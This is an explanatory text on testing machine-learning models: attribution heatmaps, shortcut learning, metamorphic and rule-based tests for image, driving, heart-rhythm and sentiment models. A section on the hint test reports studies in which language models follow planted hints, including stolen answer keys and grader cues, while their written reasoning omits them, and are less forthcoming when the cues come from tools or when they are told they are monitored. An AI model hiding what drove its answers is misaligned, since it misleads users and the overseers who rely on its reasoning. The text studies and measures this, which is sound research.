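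Gradients can also be close to zero when a network is already very confident, even for the part that made it confident. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline input $\bar x$, such as a black image, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real input $x$. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define it as

$$E(x)=(x-\bar x)\times\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha.$$

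Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT work backwards through the network, dividing the output among the neurons of each layer until every pixel has a share.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the parts of the input, and each part's score is the average difference it makes to the model's output when added to the possible combinations of the others. Twenty parts have more than a million combinations, so SHAP and similar tools approximate the scores. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results.

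### Clever Hans and the horse photographs

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. Closer examination showed that he was reading the questioner's facial expressions, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), machine learning researchers now use his name for a model's reliance on unintended cues, which is also called shortcut learning.

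*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did well on the test images of horses. But LRP heatmaps suggested that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the older model relied on the lower left corner of some images. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming the source of the picture.

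Lapuschkin and his co-authors then edited the images. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly lowered the older model's score for "horse" but hardly changed the network's score. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because they show directly that the tag affects the older model's answer.

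Looking through thousands of heatmaps takes too long, so the team also built a tool, SpRAy, that groups similar heatmaps. A person can then look at a few from each group. For the older model, the horse heatmaps fell into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding scenery, tags in upright photographs, and tags in wide ones.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked at heatmaps one by one. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of other photographs. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

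SpRAy finds the groups, but a person has to decide which ones are acceptable. For example, hurdles are a useful clue in this collection, but a model that relies on them may detect a horse in a photo of an empty racecourse.

### Training a model to be right for the right reasons

If the tester already knows which parts of an input are forbidden, a program can apply the rule. Let $a_i$ be the attribution of part $i$ and $F$ the set of forbidden parts. One possible oracle fails the model when

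$$\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|a_i|}{\sum_i|a_i|}>\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the largest share of the attribution that the tester will tolerate in the forbidden parts.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the same information during training. A person marks the forbidden inputs with a mask $A$, in which $A_{nd}=1$ if input $d$ should not matter in example $n$. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the weights small, the network minimises

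$$L=L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. The added term penalises the network when a small change to a forbidden input would affect its output. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this matters compared with getting the answers right.

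Ross and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with a small grey square added in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% for the same design on ordinary digits. After the team marked the squares as forbidden, test accuracy returned to the ordinary level. The test score revealed the problem only because the shades in the test images were random.

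Marking forbidden regions may not take much work. In an experiment with tiny coloured images, marking about 5% of the examples made the network switch from one rule to another. Fifty marked examples, or 0.2%, were enough if every training batch included some of them.

When nobody knows which inputs a model should ignore, Ross and colleagues train one model, then train another with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first relied on most. Repeating this produces several models that may be about equally accurate but use different evidence, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits with grey squares, one repeat was enough to restore ordinary accuracy.

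A list of forbidden inputs doesn't catch every bad reason. Ross and colleagues describe a model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because hospitals had given patients with asthma better care. It is reasonable for such a model to consider asthma, but asthma should have raised the predicted risk instead of lowering it.

### When a heatmap misleads

All of this assumes that attribution shows what the model used. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two simple ways to check this. One is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't depend on anything the network learned. The other is to train a second network on shuffled labels, which it can memorise but not generalise from. The two networks' heatmaps should then differ.

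Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last convolutional layer, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with GradCAM. The heatmaps from both versions hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a neural network.

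Integrated gradients had a mixed result. Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, but the outline of a bird was still visible. The outline remains because the method multiplies by the input, so part of the image always appears in the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake such a heatmap for a sensible explanation.

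*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the images. When each image contained more than one object and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too.

A method that passes may still not help anyone find a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted misleading cues in X-rays and photographs of dogs by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. To confirm that the resulting network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. More than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, compared with fewer than 10% for normal networks.

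The heatmaps highlighted a visible tag when the network used it, but also when the network ignored it. On X-rays of hands, the researchers compared each method's heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Heatmaps for networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the attribution method, and those for a normal network still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background. If the inspected images had no tag, the heatmaps also gave little sign that the network would use one.

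The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For defective classifiers, people who were not warned about misleading cues gave a median rating of 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made them somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who were warned, only TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a user-defined concept, brought the median down to 2.

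*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare them. Even so, a tester who sees a suspicious heatmap should add or remove the suspected cue and check whether the model's answer changes, as Lapuschkin's team did with the Ferrari. This test doesn't require attribution, but it only works if someone already suspects the cue.

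### Comparing regions before and after a change

The rule that a model should rely on the same part of the input after a harmless change doesn't require a list of permitted parts. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2022), in *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing*, turned it into an automatic test. An ordinary robustness test compares only the two answers. Their test also compares the regions of the image behind those answers, in these steps:

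1. The tester makes a follow-up image by, for example, blurring or rotating the seed or adding artificial snow.
2. The network classifies both images. If the answers differ, the test has found an ordinary violation.
3. If the answers match, DeepLIFT gives every pixel in each image a contribution score.
4. Otsu's method, a standard technique in image processing, picks the cut-off that best separates each image's high scores from its low ones. The program keeps only the pixels above the cut-off.
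5. The program joins neighbouring pixels into regions by filling small gaps, then deletes isolated specks.
6. If the change moved the object, the program reverses the movement. After a quarter turn to the left, for instance, it turns the regions a quarter turn to the right.
7. The program measures how much the two sets of regions overlap, and the test fails if the overlap is below 0.2.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union. If $D$ is the set of pixels in the seed's regions and $D'$ the set in the follow-up's,

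$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|D\cap D'|}{|D\cup D'|}.$$

Suppose each image has regions covering 100 pixels, and the two share 30 of those pixels. The union then has 170 pixels, so the overlap is 30/170, or about 0.18, and the test fails. Regions of equal size must share at least a third of their pixels to pass.

Joining pixels into regions seems to make DeepLIFT's results more reliable. When Yuan and colleagues kept only the regions, the networks gave the same answer for about 96% to 98% of images. When they covered the regions instead, the answer changed for 92% to 100%. With DeepLIFT's raw pixels, both figures were around 50%. The result for covered regions is weaker evidence, since a network may change its answer simply because a picture with holes is unusual.

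*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that DeepLIFT's heatmaps change when the network's weights are randomized, so they do depend on what the network has learned. But for some common networks, DeepLIFT gives the same scores as multiplying each gradient by the input. That method, like integrated gradients, leaves the object's outline visible even after the weights are randomized, so the regions DeepLIFT highlights may sometimes reflect the picture more than the network.

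Yuan and colleagues tested ten networks on three image collections. About 1.5% of the changed images got a wrong answer. Of the other 98.5%, which kept the same answer, between 20% and 30% had an overlap below 0.2. For 1,000 changed images, that works out as follows:

| Result | Number of images |
|---|---|
| Answer changes | 15 |
| Same answer, overlap below 0.2 | 197 to 296 |
| Same answer, overlap of 0.2 or more | 689 to 788 |

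The ordinary test finds 15 violations, and comparing regions adds 13 to 20 times as many. On one graphics card, the comparison slowed testing of a large network roughly fourfold, from about 6,000 ImageNet images a minute to 1,600. A small digit-recognition network slowed less, from about 30,000 images a minute to 13,000.

To choose the threshold, Yuan and colleagues asked 25 people a total of 10,000 questions. Fifteen doctoral students with experience of neural networks looked at original photographs, each with its two sets of regions, and said whether the two sets were equivalent. Each pair in a set of 2,500 went to three of these students. Ten other students, from various fields, judged another 2,500 pairs after seeing the regions for only two seconds.

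In the longer version, "yes" counted as 1, "not sure" as 0 and "no" as −1. Pairs with an overlap below 0.2 averaged around −0.75. If nobody chose "not sure", about seven in eight answers were "no". Agreement among the participants was high, with a kappa of about 0.76 in both versions (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). So 0.2 is a reasonable threshold below which two sets of regions look different to people. But the participants did not judge whether a mismatch was a fault in the network.

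### Is a different region a fault?

A test can sometimes show clearly that a network gave the right answer for the wrong reason. One network recognised a hummingbird from its head and body. After Yuan and colleagues rotated the photograph, the network still answered "hummingbird", but the region highlighted as the basis for its answer was now a flower with a similar outline. When they erased everything except the flower, the network still answered "hummingbird".

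Yuan and colleagues argue that many other cases are like this, because a classifier has to output one of its classes even when it can no longer detect the object. If a network that distinguishes cats from dogs can no longer detect the animal in a noisy picture, it will still be right half the time by chance, and an ordinary robustness test would pass those correct answers.

But a good classifier may have several valid reasons for the same answer. An ambulance has wheels, a siren and a cross on its side. If bright light hides the siren, a person will reasonably look at the cross instead. A network that does the same could fail the overlap test.

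Yuan and colleagues accept that their rule may seem too strict. They answer that driving and tracking software often uses a classifier's internal results as well as its final answer, so losing a region could cause problems in that software. That possibility is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the classifier is faulty.

A tester could get better evidence by repeating what they did with the flower. If the new region on its own shows something that isn't an ambulance, and the network still answers "ambulance", the fault is real. If the new region shows a cross on the side of a van, the alarm is probably false. A person has to look at each case, or at least at a sample. The tester could also make further harmless changes to both flagged and unflagged images. If the network's answers change more often for the flagged ones, a shift in region does predict errors.

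The results depend heavily on the threshold. Almost half of the pairs with matching answers had an overlap below 0.5. Yuan and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.8 for safety-critical networks, but nearly all the images they redrew in another artistic style would fail at that level, and none had an overlap much above it. Overlap also measures the area of the shared region rather than its importance. If a network stops using the small cross on an ambulance, it may lose its best evidence but still pass because it keeps most of its region.

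A network that relies on the wrong part of an image every time also passes. If a classifier identifies horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph, it would still use the tag after a tester slightly blurred the image. The regions it relied on would overlap almost completely, and it would answer "horse" both times. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that closing it would probably require people to mark the correct regions.

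### Checking an explanation against the model's behaviour

Attribution scores are explanations too, so a tester can check whether they are faithful. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, do this without knowing the correct scores. They change one input at a time and compare the effect with what the scores would lead a reader to expect. They test five relations:

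- Changing the feature with the highest score should move the output more than making the same change to the feature with the lowest score.
- If two models have the same top feature, changing it should move both outputs in the same direction.
- If two models have different top features, each should respond more to its own top feature than the other model does.
- Changing a feature with a score near zero should have little effect on the output or on the explanation.
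- If one of the top two features has twice the score of the other, changing it should move the output about twice as much.

Two of the relations compare models because equally accurate models can have quite different explanations. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models from six families to predict house prices in California, and another 85 to predict quality ratings for red wine. They kept every model whose error was within 15% of the best model's, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They applied the relations to SHAP and LIME scores on 50 test inputs. The table shows how often each relation failed.

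| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature matters more than bottom feature | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Same top feature, same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Different top features, different sensitivity | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| Low-scoring features have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Effects are in proportion to scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

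The scores separated the most important feature from the least important fairly well, especially for houses, but they were much worse at showing how much each feature mattered. If income scores twice as high as location, changing income doesn't necessarily have twice the effect.

The high failure rates for models with different top features apply to at most 12% of comparisons. In those comparisons, the models' behaviour matched the scores about as often as it would with random scores. Different explanations are therefore weak evidence that two models work differently.

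An explanation can violate a relation without being wrong. Suppose a model adds $100,000 to a house's price if the average local income is above $50,000. In an area where it is $80,000, income should get a high score because it explains much of the price. But raising it by $5,000 doesn't change the predicted price, so the first relation may fail. Tree and boosting models usually work by steps of this kind, and Spieker and colleagues kept only models of these types. The researchers treat a violation as a reason to look further, not as proof of a fault.

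The candidates included small neural networks, but none was accurate enough to be included in the sets tested. The failure rates therefore don't show how faithful SHAP or LIME would be for a neural network. A tester could still apply the same relations to a neural network.

### The hint test for language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The hint test checks whether that reasoning mentions something known to have changed the answer.

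Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, runs the test as follows. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B. The tester then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint has presumably influenced it, and its reasoning should say so. A model that gives a scientific argument for C without mentioning the professor fails. The score is

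$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

Young traces this approach to 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that suggested answers and similar cues changed models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. In 2025, Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

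Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement of the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, far above the 39% that Anthropic found. Young thinks that more obvious hints, changes to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference.

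The choice of judge also matters a lot. Young scored the same answers in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale words first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
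| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap is largest for the professor, probably because the word search matches almost any mention of a professor. A model might write that a professor favours C, then argue for C on other grounds as if the professor's view had no influence. Whether that counts as acknowledgement depends on what the tester wants to know.

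Users who see only the final answer learn even less. A rough keyword search found acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers.

Newer models still give explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could usually answer correctly. All of them followed simple hints, often without saying so, though the rates varied widely. The models that followed hints most often were not the ones that most often failed to mention them.

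Where the hint comes from also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences. For example, a model might receive information about the user's politics before answering a question about a local vote on resettling refugees. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool, such as an email search. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as the emails themselves.

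Gema and colleagues required the reasoning to state the decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models did this less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. A hint test that puts every hint in the user's message may therefore make a model look more open about its reasons than it would be when working through somebody's files.

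### What passing or failing the hint test means

A model could pass the hint test by citing the hint every time, so the test needs control cases in which the hint made no difference. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) includes equal numbers of cases where the hint changed the answer and cases where it didn't. When asked to explain their answers, base models almost never mentioned the hint. The researchers also showed the same conversations to Claude Opus and asked it to explain the other model's answers. When a user had stated an opinion, Opus always said that the opinion had caused the answer. It was right only in the cases where the opinion had done so, which was no better than chance.

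Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that fails the hint test by omitting the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short explanation has to leave things out. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. So the reasoning had often helped to produce the answer, even though it never mentioned the hint.

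They also asked for many explanations of the same answer. With the professor hint, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in hidden data or formatting.

This shows that leaving out a hint is not always a fixed habit, but it's not much comfort to someone who reads a single explanation. If a model mentions the professor in only 13% of its explanations, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

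$$1-(1-0.13)^{16}\approx0.89.$$

Someone who reads a single explanation would still not learn about the professor's opinion 87% of the time. Even if an argument for C did lead the model to choose C, it can mislead a reader who doesn't know that the professor's opinion prompted the argument.

A model can acknowledge a hint and still follow it. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, and found that acknowledgement can increase along with errors towards the hinted answer. The paper recommends measuring, on the same questions, whether the answer is correct, whether it follows the hint, and whether the model acknowledges the hint in the form it was given, since a model may mention a written hint but omit a visual one.

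## What can knowledge of the application add?

The rules for robustness, fairness and explanations apply to almost any task, so they leave out much of what people know about a particular task. A driver knows that a car shouldn't speed up towards a red light, and a cardiologist knows how long an abnormal heart rhythm has to last before it counts. Testers can turn such facts into pass-or-fail rules, but they have to decide how strict each rule should be.

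### Steering in fog and rain

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving competition. Its tool, also called DeepTest, alters photographs from a car's camera by changing their brightness, contrast or angle, blurring them, or adding fog or rain with Photoshop filters.

As in the earlier rain example, the steering angle has to stay within a tolerance. Tian and colleagues based theirs on the network's usual error:

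$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta'_i)^2\le\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's steering angle for photograph $i$, $\theta'_i$ is the network's angle for the changed copy, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unchanged photographs. The tester chooses $\lambda$.

This rule compares the network's output with the human driver's action rather than with the network's earlier output. It therefore needs a label for every seed, but it can catch a network that makes the same large mistake in sunshine and in rain.

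It also allows larger errors from a less accurate network. Tian and colleagues scaled the angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, the car's maximum, and measured mean squared errors from 0.05 for the best network to 0.10 for the worst. If those errors are in the scaled units, setting $\lambda$ to 5 lets the best network be up to 12.5 degrees off and the worst almost 18.

The number of violations depends heavily on $\lambda$:

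| $\lambda$ | Violations in fog | Violations in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

With $\lambda$ set to 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 violations across all types of change, 4,112 of them from one network tested with fog. The researchers checked the violations themselves and judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms, though they call this check subjective.

Some changes to a photograph alter the correct steering angle. If a tester rotates the photograph by 30 degrees, someone has to look at the result to tell how the car should steer. For simple changes such as rotation and blur, Tian and colleagues kept only those that left the network's average error close to its usual level. This removes many unfair tests, but it would also remove a mild blur that revealed a serious fault by making the network fail on most photographs.

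Retraining one network on foggy and rainy images reduced its mean squared error from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. Its error on the original photographs fell slightly too.

### Labels that change too quickly

The rule against flickering boxes in video comes from Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. They wrote it as a more general rule about time. A model assertion is a short piece of code that looks at a model's inputs and outputs and signals a likely error. If $y_t$ is what the network reports about an object at time $t$, the output breaks the rule when there are three times $t_1<t_2<t_3$ with

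$$y_{t_1}=y_{t_3}\ne y_{t_2}\quad\text{and}\quad t_3-t_1<T.$$

For video, $y_t$ records whether the network detects a particular car, and the developer chooses the time limit $T$. A car that the network detects, misses and detects again within $T$ seconds has flickered. A car that it detects only for a moment also breaks the rule. The program usually can't identify cars by their number plates, so it has to track each car's box from frame to frame.

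Their rule about boxes inside other boxes, in its exact form, flags three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily.

The rule about time also works for heart recordings. European cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Medical researchers told Kang and colleagues that networks can switch between labels faster than that. The team therefore set $T$ to 30 seconds and used the network's label as $y_t$, so a change from normal to atrial fibrillation and back within 30 seconds counts as a violation. They applied the rule to a public collection of 8,528 recordings, using a type of network that had outperformed cardiologists in earlier work.

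A random sample of 50 alarms from each rule was checked by hand. The network had made an error in all 50 for heart rhythms and for overlapping boxes, in 48 for flickering cars, and in 44 for cars that appeared too briefly. The two false alarms for flickering and the six for brief appearances came from mistakes in tracking the cars. By the rule of three, even 50 real errors out of 50 are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

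These checks do not measure how many errors the rules miss. If a patient has atrial fibrillation throughout a recording and the network labels all of it normal, the network passes because the label never changes.

The video rules caught some errors where the network's confidence was higher than for about 94% of its boxes. Methods such as DeepGini, which start with the inputs the network is least certain about, would probably have missed them.

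A violation can also suggest a correction. When a car disappears for one frame, the program can add a box at the average of its positions in the frames just before and after. Kang and colleagues retrained the video network on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker rule. Its score on a standard measure of object detection rose from 34.4 to 49.9 with no new human labels. For heart rhythms, the same approach raised accuracy only from 70.7% to 72.1%.

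### Simple sentences with known answers

A program that judges whether a customer's message is positive, negative or neutral has to handle negation, names and changes of mind. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method in which testers list the abilities a task needs and test each one separately. It uses three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. From a template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", a program can generate "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences, all negative. The tester labels the template once instead of labelling every sentence.
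- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city with another. The model fails if its answer changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make it more positive, so the model fails if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1.

Invariance and directional tests need no labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on unlabelled tweets to airlines. In November 2019 they tested sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The table shows how often each service failed.

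| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: a negated negative, as in "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Functionality: a negation at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Invariance: add a random link or username | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

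These figures show that a commercial product could fail on very ordinary sentences, but not how often customers got wrong answers, because the researchers chose to publish tests with high failure rates. The services tested are also long out of date.

The research model BERT had a similar problem. It was 91.5% accurate on held-out sentences containing a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests with the negation at the end.

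Passing a simple test is weaker evidence than failing one. All three commercial services correctly classified sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the services are fair.

### From traffic law to test images

A program can easily fill in a sentence template, but a driving rule may apply to a scene that few photographs show. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make pictures of such scenes.

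Each requirement states a condition and what the network must do when that condition holds. For example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. This rule comes from a Virginia law against following too closely, which the state's driving manual explains as a gap of two to four seconds. The researchers chose a distance they considered shorter than any such gap and forbade only acceleration, so that every violation of the test rule would also violate the law, even if the test missed some illegal driving.

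The method has four steps:

1. A program describes each training image in fixed terms, such as "within 10 metres" or "in the same lane". For driving, it gets these from a map of the objects in a simulated scene. For some other images, it puts yes-or-no questions to a model that can process pictures.
2. The program selects the images that meet the condition and fine-tunes an image generator on them.
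3. The generator makes new images that should also meet the condition.
4. The tester runs the network on the new images, and a program checks its output, for instance that it doesn't accelerate.

Fine-tuning matters because the original generator sometimes showed cars driving the wrong way or changed the height of the camera.

Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving network on seven requirements from Virginia law, using 1,000 images for each, and repeated the experiment ten times. The network never violated two requirements and violated another two in only 0.3% of tests. It failed much more often on the other three, which covered close vehicles, red or yellow lights, and green lights.

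Most of the failures at red lights were real violations of the rule as written, which required the network to slow down. But in the pictures the researchers examined, the light was far down the road. They suggest that a developer could limit the rule to lights within, say, 25 metres.

The green-light rule required the network to accelerate if no vehicle was within 10 metres in its lane. About 11% of tests failed, but all 30 failures that the researchers inspected were false alarms, because the generator had put a vehicle too close. After they retrained the generator without images of vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and that was also a false alarm.

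Mozumder and colleagues report false-positive rates below 11.5%, but they calculate the rates as a share of all tests. Every alarm a developer sees could therefore still be false, as with the green light.

The method also works with textbook facts. One requirement from zoology is that a network must label an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs as some kind of bird. Three ImageNet classifiers with 85% to 87% accuracy passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of such tests for birds, hoofed animals, insects and snakes. The bird test accepts any of 59 bird labels, so passing it is easier than choosing the exact label, and failing it is a worse mistake than choosing the wrong bird.

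### Checking a network in use

Testers can also apply rules to real inputs after a network's release, when nobody has labelled them. Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, built a tool called ICOS that flags an answer if it breaks a rule of any of these kinds:

- Domain rules come from people who know where the inputs come from. If a camera points at a garden, for example, "aeroplane" must be a wrong answer.
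- Data rules come from the training examples. A program finds patterns of pixels that nearly always go with one label, and ICOS flags any other label for an image with that pattern.
- Model rules come from the probabilities that the network gives to each class. A program learns which patterns of probabilities accompany correct answers on validation data.

The researchers call these rules invariants. They tested ICOS on twelve networks, three for each set of images:

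| Images | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 76% to 78% | Under 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61% to 69% | 22% to 29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78% to 82% | 22% to 28% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 78% to 84% | 36% to 46% |

At these rates, ICOS would flag about 27 real errors and 7 correct answers out of 1,000 digits for a network that is 96.5% accurate. The total of 34 is close to the true 35 errors, so ICOS estimates the accuracy well even though it misses some errors. For an ImageNet network that is 58% accurate, it would flag about 356 real errors and 268 correct answers out of 1,000 images. Counting all of these as errors would put the accuracy at 38%.

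The domain rules in this experiment were artificial. For the digits, the researchers supposed that users entered 0, 3, 6, 8 and 9 in one form, 1, 4 and 7 in another, and 2 and 5 in a third. This sorts the images by their true labels, so the rules gave partial information about the correct answer. Without the domain rules, the data and model rules found only 13% of the errors on digits.

A related tool, DNN-OS, uses the same three kinds of rule. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) gives a driving example in which the network fails if it accelerates when the car is already travelling at the speed limit of 50 km/h.

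They tested DNN-OS on digits, again with three forms. After three rounds of new data, they swapped the labels 2 and 7 to simulate a change in what the inputs mean. The network's accuracy fell from 86% to 70%. DNN-OS estimated the new accuracy at 68%, while SelfChecker, which looks for inconsistencies inside the network, estimated it at 87%.

Because DNN-OS gave a low estimate, people labelled 500 images, and the researchers used them to retrain the network. After three rounds, accuracy reached 89%. SelfChecker did not trigger any new labelling, and accuracy stayed at about 70%.

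DNN-OS detected the swap because 2 and 7 belonged to different forms. In the earlier ICOS experiments, the researchers also swapped 6 and 8, which belonged to the same form. The domain rules could not detect that change, and ICOS did as badly as SelfChecker.

### Who writes the rules, and what do they cost?

Developers often write a rule after they notice a repeated mistake, such as flickering boxes. Other developers start from a law, a medical guideline or a textbook. The code is usually short; none of Kang and colleagues' rules took more than 60 lines. Generating images takes more computation, because Mozumder and colleagues fine-tuned a separate generator for each driving requirement, which took about 80 minutes on a powerful graphics card.

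Coming up with good rules may be the harder part. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service. The team thought of about 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and found many previously unknown faults in a product that it already tested extensively.

In a separate experiment, 18 people each had two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Those without help wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 faults worth fixing. Those given a list of abilities to test averaged 10.2 tests and 5.5 faults, and those also given templates averaged 13.5 and 6.2. The list clearly helped, but with only six people in each group, the small gain from templates could be chance.

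Developers also have to maintain the rules. If they change the training data, they have to extract ICOS's data and model rules again. They can keep the domain rules until the application changes, for instance when a company replaces one input form with two.

### Exceptions and disagreements

Even a rule based on law can be too strict. At 10 miles per hour, a two-second gap is only about 9 metres. A car in slow traffic could therefore keep a legal gap, speed up slightly and still break the 10-metre rule. The green-light rule makes no exception for a pedestrian who is still crossing.

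The heart-rhythm rule may also be stricter than its source. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the guideline sets a minimum length for atrial fibrillation, but not for the normal rhythm between two episodes. A real ten-second return to normal rhythm would violate their rule.

A tester can allow for exceptions by applying the rule to fewer inputs, as with nearby red lights, or by accepting more answers. CheckList accepts both "positive" and "neutral" for "The food is not poor", since people could reasonably choose either. Either approach reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Kang and colleagues' assertions can also return a severity score instead of a pass or fail, so a team can look at the worst cases first.

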